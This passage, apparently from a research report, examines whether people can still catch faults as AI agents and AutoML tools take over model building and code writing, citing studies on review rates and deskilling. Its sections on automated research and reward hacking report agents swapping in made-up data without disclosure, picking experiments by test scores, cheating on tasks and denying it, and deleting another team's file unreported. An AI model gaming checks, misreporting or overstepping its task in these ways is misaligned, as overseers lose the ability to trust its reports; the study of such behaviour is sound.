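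Not all of the developers needed the missing checks. One trained a model to recognise household noises, such as the microwave finishing. The model worked only in the developer's own home, but it did not need to work anywhere else. The interview questions were also open-ended, so someone who did not mention overfitting may still have looked for it.

### What changes a user's mind

In *Trust in AutoML*, Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020) tested how the display affects trust. They showed 20 students with machine-learning experience, 15 of them graduates, screenshots of an IBM tool that had produced four pipelines for deciding on loans. With the standard screens, 17 students said they would not deploy any of the pipelines. Each student also saw a version that added either charts of the input data or a diagram of how the tool constructed new features. With this addition, 16 said they would deploy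 one.

The extra display did not improve the pipelines. The charts might have given students a good reason to trust the data. The diagram only showed how the tool had searched for features, yet nine of the ten students who saw it were willing to deploy. The study had no faulty pipeline, so we can't tell whether the students' caution or their confidence was the better response.

The students also ranked 27 pieces of information by how much each mattered for trust. Performance scores came first, so the students would probably have looked at the 61% before asking how it was produced. The types of model the tool had considered came 20th, and how it had divided the data came 24th. The last two are close to the facts someone needs to judge whether the winning score is inflated.

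### What data scientists caught

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) came closest to measuring a detection rate. It studied interpretability tools, which produce charts meant to show why a model makes its predictions. Many AutoML products include similar charts. Eleven data scientists and machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company each received a dataset, a finished model and one of two tools. One tool plots a separate curve for each feature in a generalised additive model, the type used in the air pollution study. The other, SHAP, can explain more complicated models by dividing the credit for each prediction among the features.

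The data came from the 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers built in six problems that data scientists had told them were common.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Changed the age to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 |
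| Redundant features | Included education twice, as a label and as a number | 3 |
| Arbitrary groups | Put weekly working hours into broad bands | 3 |
| Old data | Asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 |
| Too little evidence | Asked how to improve the model using 20 wrong predictions | 8 |

Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, or about 42%. The last two rows raise that figure, and in both of them the question was a strong hint. The first four problems were in the data, and participants noticed them in 11 of 44 possible cases, or 25%. The scoring was generous, since any sign of confusion or suspicion counted and the researchers asked about each affected feature by name. Yet participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

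The false ages produced a spike in the chart at age 38. One participant saw it and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. For each of the three kinds of chart, no more than 6% could accurately describe what the score meant, and about half misunderstood it completely. About two thirds still leaned towards deploying the model. For roughly half the respondents, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These respondents were less confident in the model but rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did.

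Experience helped somewhat. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy. This is some evidence that trained people oversee models better, though cautious people may also be more likely to stay in the field. These results don't show that the charts made anyone perform worse, because no group worked without them. Participants in the first study were also working with unfamiliar data and might have found more in their own. But someone who receives a finished model from an AutoML tool is in a similar position to these participants, who hadn't built the model either.

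In the interviews, AutoML users described sensible checks, but the interviewers did not test whether those checks worked. In the experiment by Kaur and colleagues, people with similar backgrounds missed most of the planted faults and still felt confident.

### When developers treat experts as data collectors

A doctor or records clerk might have noticed some failures that a data scientist would miss, such as the late diagnosis codes, but they can only help if developers ask them. For *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 developers building AI for places with few resources. The developers relied on domain experts such as farmers and radiologists, but treated them as data collectors and gave them standardised, repetitive tasks. When the data was poor, developers blamed the experts' work habits, and some saw the experts as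 lazy or corrupt.

These interviews are evidence of lost influence, not of skill decay, despite the word "deskilling" in the title. A radiologist who spends the day labelling images for a developer may still know what is wrong with the labels. The detection rate falls because the person who could spot the failure has no say in the model. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of how machine-learning researchers define experts, cites this work as an example of expertise that developers both seek out and devalue. Because the interviews were with developers, they are more direct evidence of attitudes than of consequences, and they don't show that automation caused those attitudes.

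Domain experts can still contribute when AutoML is used. A research manager who built models for traditional industries told Sun and colleagues that the most valuable part of the job was turning experts' knowledge into a target for a model, such as a reasonable level of stock in a supply chain. AutoML could not do that. It can also let domain experts build models themselves. Most of the non-experts in machine learning whom Yang and colleagues studied knew their own subject well, and even those who hired consultants led the interpretation of the data and objected to proposed changes that made no sense. They could judge whether a column meant what its name suggested, but few knew to ask how well the model would perform on new cases.

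## AI agents that build models and the people who review their work

An AutoML user still has to prepare the data, but someone with an AI agent can describe the goal in a sentence and let the agent decide which records to use, how to split them and when to stop. People then make fewer decisions and have more finished work to check.

### From request to result

Suppose the hospital's analyst asks an agent to improve the readmission model and gives it access to the records. The agent lists the files, prints a few rows, writes a plan and then a program that fits a first model. It reads the program's output, such as an error message or an AUC, and uses it to write the next version. The agent repeats this many times and may start other agents to try several ideas at once. When the score stops improving or the time runs out, it picks a version and writes a summary.

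The analyst gets the summary, the score and the code. In a software team, the code usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that marks every added and deleted line. A colleague can comment on it, approve it or reject it before someone merges it into the shared code. There is often also a log of every command and result. Suppose the agent found on its fourteenth attempt that patient weights were missing, and dropped every stay with no recorded weight. That would remove 97% of the stays in the diabetes data, but it takes only one short line of code, and the summary may not mention it. An analyst preparing the table by hand would have had to make that decision themselves.

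Some of this work is easy to check. *When AI builds itself*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of two or three days, and the engineer could tell that the fix worked because the jobs stopped crashing.

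A research result is harder to judge. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of roughly $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. But the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and nobody could have learned that from the 97% score.

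### Faults in automated research

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two AI systems that take a research task and return a finished paper. Agent Laboratory reviews the literature, plans, prepares data, runs experiments and writes up the results. The AI Scientist v2 explores a tree of experiments and develops the most promising ones. By then, papers from such systems had passed peer review at several workshops and one main conference, with varying amounts of human help.

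The researchers invented a task so that the language models could not have been trained on it. Each example was a row of coloured shapes, which was accepted or rejected according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth shape". They then looked for four faults.

*Choosing convenient test data.* Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets. Each dataset had a meaningless name and came with the best previous score on it. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, regardless of how the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 took 47% of its picks from the easiest of five difficulty levels. That share fell to 18% when the researchers hid the previous scores, which had indicated how difficult each dataset was.

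*Data leakage.* The researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a model that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test answers. Neither system used them, but The AI Scientist v2 scored 97% or more in four of its 20 runs because it had replaced the supplied data with a sample or with data it had made up. Agent Laboratory made a similar swap twice, and neither resulting paper disclosed it.

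*Misusing metrics.* The systems could report two equally valid scores, and the researchers arranged the data so that one looked better. Neither system consistently picked the better-looking score. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-based score in all 20 runs when the instructions listed it first, and usually reported both when they listed it second. The AI Scientist v2 sometimes replaced both scores with one it had not been asked to use.

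Researchers tested whether The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory used test-set results to select experiments. Each system chose the best of five finished experiments. The researchers then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

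The last fault is another case of the leaderboard problem, but here the search has also used the test set, which can no longer serve as an independent check. The systems are designed to feed test results into the step that picks a winner, so a better language model would not necessarily remove this fault. The other faults may depend more on the model. Both systems ran on models that are now well out of date, and two systems are too few to show how common any of these faults is today.

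Some failures were obvious. Seven of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs in the leakage test scored between 49% and 54% on a task where guessing gives 50%. But the made-up data produced scores of 100%, which look like success unless the reader knows that the labels contain errors.

### What the logs reveal

Luo and colleagues also measured how much a reviewer needs to see. For each type of fault, they collected 200 projects, half with the fault and half without, and planted some faults by hand where too few had occurred naturally. The reviewer was a language model with instructions on what to look for.

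| What the reviewer had | Faulty projects flagged | Sound projects flagged | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 47% | 44% | 51% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78% | 30% | 74% |

With only the paper, the reviewer performed at about the level of chance. Its accuracy on data leakage rose from 45.5% to 80% once it had the logs and code. This is consistent with the civil war papers, where nobody could have found the leaks by reading the articles. Even skilled reviewers can therefore have a low detection rate if they receive too little material.

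The false alarms matter more than the table suggests, because half the projects in the test were faulty. Suppose only one project in ten is faulty and the reviewer checks 100. It flags about 8 of the 10 faulty projects and 27 of the 90 sound ones, so a person has to go through 35 projects to find the 8 faulty ones. Nobody has repeated the test with human reviewers, who might reason better about a log but would also tire of reading it.

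### Agents that game the score

The faults above look mostly like carelessness. In other tests, agents have passed an automatic check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent building a model might edit the scoring script or copy the test answers.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to record how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it averages the results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).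 In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

These are not tests of model building, and Gray Swan chose scenarios that give agents a chance to cheat, so the rates in everyday work may be quite different. The difference between models still matters to reviewers. If the rates held, 1,000 tasks would contain about 8 cheats with the best model and more than 600 with the worst. A reviewer who found no cheats in the first 50 results would have evidence that the worst model was cheating less than expected, but would learn very little about the best model, which would often produce 50 clean results anyway.

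Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. On a new problem, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record.

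This weakens an assumption in the formula for undetected failures, which treats p, the share of faulty models, as independent of what reviewers find. If agents share a record of past work, one cheat can raise p for all later models. A reviewer who catches the cheat but leaves it in the record prevents that failure but may make others more likely.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The institute did not prompt any model to cheat, and it counted any action that broke an explicit rule or went outside the permitted scope as cheating. Another language model read the full record of each run and may have missed cases, so the institute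 calls its counts lower bounds. The US standards agency NIST used a similar tool on older test results, and people confirmed every case of successful cheating that NIST reported. In one kind of cheating, "solution contamination", the agent solves the task with information it would not have in real use, which is very close to data leakage.

The logs are again the best place to look for misbehavior. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, which evaluates AI models, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived someone. In five cases the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. The collection covers only incidents that someone noticed, however, and logs help only if a person or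 another program reads them.

### How much work the laboratories have handed over

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. Anthropic put the share for September at over 90% in a securities filing, Infobae reported in October 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a figure of 80% for OpenAI from Greg Brockman of that company, and a statement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI generates 75% of new code there and engineers approve it. The companies may count differently, so these figures are a poor basis for ranking them.

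The share of code written by AI doesn't show who made the decisions, because an engineer can specify a design in detail and have an agent type it. Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to responsibility, and estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Bodkin and colleagues explain that "leads" means the AI does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. These estimates rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The definition requires a person to approve the work but not to understand it, so someone who approves everything without reading it would still count as supervising.

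In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the newest model as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also gives a reason to doubt the figure. It offers a guess that staff working about five times as fast would double the pace of AI progress, so a real fourfold gain should be easy to notice.

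The amount of code still matters to reviewers, even if much of it adds little value, because someone has to read it. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge.

Anthropic also offers evidence that Claude's work needs less correction. Its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year. This could be because the work has improved, or because staff are reviewing it less carefully. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks also rose, from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Another copy of Claude judges each session, and counts it as a success if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. A failure that nobody noticed could therefore count as a success.

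*Our latest work*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists a November 2026 report in which the group tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees. People who approve such work without reading it are therefore taking a real risk, even with the best models available.

### What staff describe

Some people in the laboratories say they no longer follow the work. One Anthropic employee, whom the company quotes anonymously, had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything works and nothing they do seems to matter. On other days everything breaks and, the employee said, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

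OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote in a personal statement on AI risk that people were "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models carry out, and added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A colleague who posts under the name roon wrote that staff have little choice but to ask a second copy of the Astra model to read what the first produced. According to roon, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Bodkin and colleagues quote both statements.

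These statements are good evidence that some staff have stopped reading code, because the staff are describing their own habits. The statements are weaker evidence about skill. The Anthropic employee who cannot explain a breakdown may be as good at finding bugs as ever, but is now working on a system they did not write. Any engineer who takes over a stranger's code has the same trouble, and spending time reading it usually helps. If the employee's skills had decayed, they would struggle even with familiar code. Selsam mentions lost ability together with lost will, but does not say how to tell the two apart.

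We also don't know how typical these people are. Anthropic picked its quotations from internal discussions, and Selsam was writing to warn people. A staff survey would help, and testing engineers would help more, for example by asking them to explain a change they had approved the week before. Bodkin and colleagues propose formal audits of this kind.

### Review on GitHub

No leading laboratory publishes figures on how closely people read what its agents produce, so Bodkin and colleagues studied public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and review each other's changes. They covered 2,135 projects from 224 organisations that develop AI, and compared the first three months of 2024 with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. The projects merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests in each quarter studied.

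They recognised AI use from traces such as a "Generated with Claude Code" note, an agent's account name or a branch name that certain tools create. By the last quarter, these traces appeared in 17% of pull requests. The true share is higher, because many tools leave no traces and some ways of merging code erase them. They put the 42 accounts that had merged 300 or more changes in any quarter into a separate group of bulk accounts.

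A change counted as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. For reviewed changes, the researchers also counted the comments people left on particular lines.

| Group | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 77–78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
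| AI use detected | none detected | 71% | none detected | 1.4 |
| Bulk accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

The review rate for changes without detected AI use stayed near 80%, while comments per line fell by roughly half. Changes with detected AI use had a somewhat lower review rate, but that gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of changes. A few busy projects probably account for the gap.

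The steady 80% leaves out the bulk accounts, whose share of merged changes tripled from about 5% to 15%. Across all three groups, the share of changes with a human review, estimated from the monthly counts, fell from 76% to 68%, which is a fall in r in the formula. Without the bulk accounts, it fell only from 77.4% to 77.0%. Bodkin and colleagues defined these accounts by volume alone and did not look at what they submitted, so some may do routine work that needs little review. In the 332 projects active throughout, 44% of bulk changes still had a human review in June 2026, so most of the drop to 20% comes from projects that were not active in every quarter.

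Comments per line fell mostly because changes got longer, and partly because each change received fewer comments. Among changes without detected AI use, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the average number of comments on it fell from about 1.45 to 1.1. Changes with detected AI use were longer still, at about 770 lines, but also received about 1.1 comments on average, so reviewers seem to write about one comment per change, however long it is.

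Comments per line are only a proxy for attention. A reviewer can read 600 lines closely and have no comments, or leave three comments about spelling and miss a data leak. Automated reviewers may have pointed out the obvious problems first. The line count also includes generated files, which nobody would normally read. Still, reviewers probably gave each line less thought than before, because they had much more to read. The median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024.

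The figures don't directly measure skill. Comments per line will fall if a reviewer of unchanged ability gets three times as much code and no more time, but they will also fall if the reviewer's ability declines while the volume stays the same. To separate these causes, researchers would need to give reviewers a fixed amount of time to check changes with known faults. Bodkin and colleagues similarly say that a drop in their measures is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that understanding is poor, and that a steady rate doesn't prove it is good.

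### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The researchers had records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

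The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues compared each developer before and after adopting AI, allowed for trends that affected everyone, and attributed a gain of about 1.5 times to AI. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at once, so its cause is unclear.

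The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment written by a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

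The number of pull requests with no human review grew about ninefold. Before the change, about 11 of every 100 had none. Afterward, the company handled 310 in the time it had previously taken to handle 100, and about 99 of them had no human review, though many of those did get an automated one.

This is the clearest case of review overload so far. The review load doubled within months, and reviewers kept up their reviews with comments while adding approvals without comments, as we would expect from people with a fixed amount of time for careful reading. This could happen without any loss of skill, but the study can't rule out such a loss because nobody tested the reviewers.

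Some of the results are reassuring. Allowing for size, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging, which suggests that colleagues were not approving them without scrutiny. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Authors were also no more likely to open a bug fix in the two weeks after an AI-written change than to open a new feature. If agents had been adding a lot of code that failed immediately, at least one of these figures would probably have risen.

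### What a reverted change can reveal

A team reverts a change only after someone has noticed a problem, traced it to that change and decided that undoing it is the best response. This works well for obvious failures, such as a page that stops loading, but badly for silent ones. If an agent adds the late diagnosis codes to the readmission model and the AUC jumps, the team probably won't revert the change, because it may well look like an improvement.

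Such failures can also go unnoticed for longer than the ten months that He and colleagues observed after the target was set. Brain-imaging researchers used AFNI for 15 years before anyone found its programming error, and the fault in S-Plus lasted six or seven years. A study of reversions during most of that time would have missed both errors.

A steady reversion rate can hide a decline in oversight, because it depends on how many faults the team notices as well as how many there are. In an invented example, 50 of every 1,000 changes are faulty. At first, reviewers stop 30 of them, and the team later notices and reverts 10 of the remaining 20, leaving 10 in place. Then reviewers become overloaded and stop only 20. The team, which now also knows the code less well, notices and reverts only a third of the remaining 30. There are still 10 reversions per 1,000 changes, but 20 faults stay in place.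 If the number of changes has also tripled, 60 faults stay in place, six times as many as before, though the reversion rate is the same.

He and colleagues recognise most of this. They interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and note that reversions and quick fixes miss many defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They also found that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. The extra fixes could mean that developers had time for old bugs, as Anthropic says of its own staff, or that the new code contained more bugs. He and colleagues could not tell, because they did not have the company's records of which bug each fix addressed.

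## Whether practitioners lose skills or never acquire them

Finding out whether reviewers have become less able requires testing them, because records of reviews and reversions can't show it. Most of the tests so far come from programming and medicine. The best-known argument for expecting a loss of skill was made about industrial control rooms more than forty years ago.

### Bainbridge's argument

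Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a plant can add to the problems of its human operators instead of removing them. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, built the argument roughly like this:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people the rest, which mostly means watching the system and taking over when it fails.
2. When people have to take over, something is usually wrong, so they need more skill than ordinary running requires.
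3. Skill fades without use. A once-expert operator who has only been watching may overcorrect and send the process swinging around its target. Knowledge that people rarely use also becomes harder to recall.
4. People learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practice doesn't stick.
5. The first operators of an automated plant learned their trade on a manual one. The next generation won't have that experience.

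The plants that fail least may therefore need to spend the most on training. Premise 3 describes the loss of skills, and premises 4 and 5 describe the failure to acquire them. Bainbridge also pointed out that even a highly motivated person can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour, but that is a limit on attention and applies to experts too.

Some of this does not apply well to model development. A reactor operator may have seconds to respond, and an aircraft's crew cannot pause the flight to think. A hospital can usually delay a model by a week, so a reviewer who has forgotten how a Cox model works has time to look it up.

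The fourth premise is the most open to doubt because it assumes that practice comes with accurate feedback. An operator who opens a valve too far sees the process swing, but an analyst who includes late diagnosis codes sees an AUC of 0.97, which looks like success. People who build models by hand find out quickly when their code crashes, while their silent failures go unnoticed or earn praise. Someone could therefore build models for twenty years, become very good at fixing crashes and remain poor at noticing leaks, which would help explain why trained machine-learning researchers leak data so often. If so, automation takes away practice that never taught people to notice silent failures. Practice would still help those who learn of their silent failures later, for instance when a colleague finds the leak or the model does badly in use.

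### Learning a library with and without AI

The most direct evidence on whether AI use keeps people from acquiring skills comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The study recruited 52 people, mostly professional or freelance programmers, who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two pieces of code: a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. All of them could read instructions and search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request.

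Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's concepts. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code, since anyone can correct a syntax error with a quick search.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it, according to Anthropic's summary. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors and narrowest on reading code, although Shen and Tamkin had not planned that breakdown in advance. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. However, everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

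Errors probably explain much of the gap. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median participant with AI. Some of the errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them meant learning what the quiz would later test. But these errors produced a message on the screen, so the experiment supports Bainbridge's fourth premise for failures that give feedback and does not test it for silent ones.

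Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |
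| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other twelve averaged 33%. People chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts might have scored well anyway. Researchers would have to assign the ways of working at random to find out whether asking for explanations protects learning. People who retyped the assistant's code by hand did no better on the quiz than people who pasted it, which is evidence against a popular remedy.

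The experiment lasted about an hour and covered one library. Tom Smykowski, a critic quoted by InfoQ (2026), correctly objects that it measures how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general. This doesn't make the result less relevant to whether practitioners acquire skills in the first place. Practitioners also have to keep learning new things, and in the experiment even participants with seven or more years of experience scored lower on average with AI than without it.

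### Longer courses show no clear loss

Studies of whole programming courses are less alarming. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies with 1,069 learners to compare exam results after teaching with and without AI. Learners with AI scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.47, so there was no clear effect either way.

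The result depended on whether learners could still use AI in the exam. Where they could, they scored 0.76 standard deviations higher. Where they could not, the difference was close to zero (−0.06, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.24). Only the second figure measures what people can do by themselves. Shen and Tamkin found a deficit of 0.74 standard deviations, about twice the largest average loss in that interval.

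Both results can be right. In a course lasting several weeks, a teacher sets exercises, students expect an exam, and anyone who falls behind has time to catch up. Shen and Tamkin told participants to work as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee whatever they learned. A junior analyst with a deadline is arguably in a situation closer to theirs. Results also varied widely across the course studies, so an average near zero may include some courses where AI helped and others where it did harm. We can't infer much about oversight from any of this, because a programming exam mostly tests whether students can write working code.

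If newcomers do learn less, the damage will take years to appear. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that AI takes over the routine software work that companies used to give to juniors, and that a junior who learns badly in 2025 would not be doing senior work until 2030 to 2035. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, the management researcher Matt Beane says that senior engineers get faster with AI while juniors miss out on working alongside them. This is plausible, but there is no long-term data to support it yet.

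### Experienced doctors without their AI

The most widely cited evidence on skill decay comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI software to highlight possible growths on the screen in late 2021. After that, the centres used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done in the three months before the software was introduced with those done on days without it in the three months after.

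The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

Every doctor in the study got the AI, so there is no comparison group to show whether detection would have fallen that winter anyway. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, though over a third of cases had no recorded reason for the examination. Sánchez also lists seasonal variation and gradual trends as possible explanations.

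Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost skill. Three months is a short time to forget a technique after 27 years, and they kept practising, with 648 colonoscopies done without AI in the second period and 734 with it. They may instead have lost the habit of searching hard. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a news report on the research, quotes the team's explanation that people who work with such tools can become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without them. An adenoma missed through inattention is just as bad for the patient, but the remedy would be different. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per patient stayed the same at about 0.06, although these were too rare for a reliable comparison.

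A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more, which doesn't require a laboratory result. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards, which was no different from the share before AI once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

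The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. That would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. But their trial could have missed a modest loss. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, and the less experienced ones were on average 17 months further into the study by the last phase. They would normally have improved in that time, so a flat result might hide a loss. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. The trial also used a different AI product and a different measure from the Polish study.

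### Programmers, analysts and accountants who lose the tool

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky, who compared about 36,000 GitHub users before and after Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks. That slowdown would show skill decay only if the experienced programmers were slower than before they ever had ChatGPT, since losing a useful tool can slow people whose skills are intact.

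In a newer experiment, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 69 students, researchers and professional developers produce code both with and without AI, and tested what they knew about it (*Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era*, 2026). With AI, the median participant completed more than twice as much of the task, but median correctness on technical questions about the code fell from 100% to 87.5%. That loss is modest relative to the gain in output, and it concerns familiarity with one program, which people can usually recover by reading it. The laboratory staff who no longer look at raw code may have the same problem on a much larger scale.

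The evidence closest to data analysis comes from work by Wiles and colleagues, which Shen and Tamkin cite. Consultants without a technical background were given AI and did data science tasks. They could do more with AI, but not once they no longer had it. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton. In the terms used here, this is the entry effect together with non-acquisition, because the AI let untrained people do the work without their learning to do it themselves.

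People can also learn from the tools they use. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, found that call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant still worked faster during its outages than they had before they got it, presumably because they had learned good answers from its suggestions. But an answer to a customer is short and the worker soon sees whether it helped, which isn't true of a thousand lines of model code.

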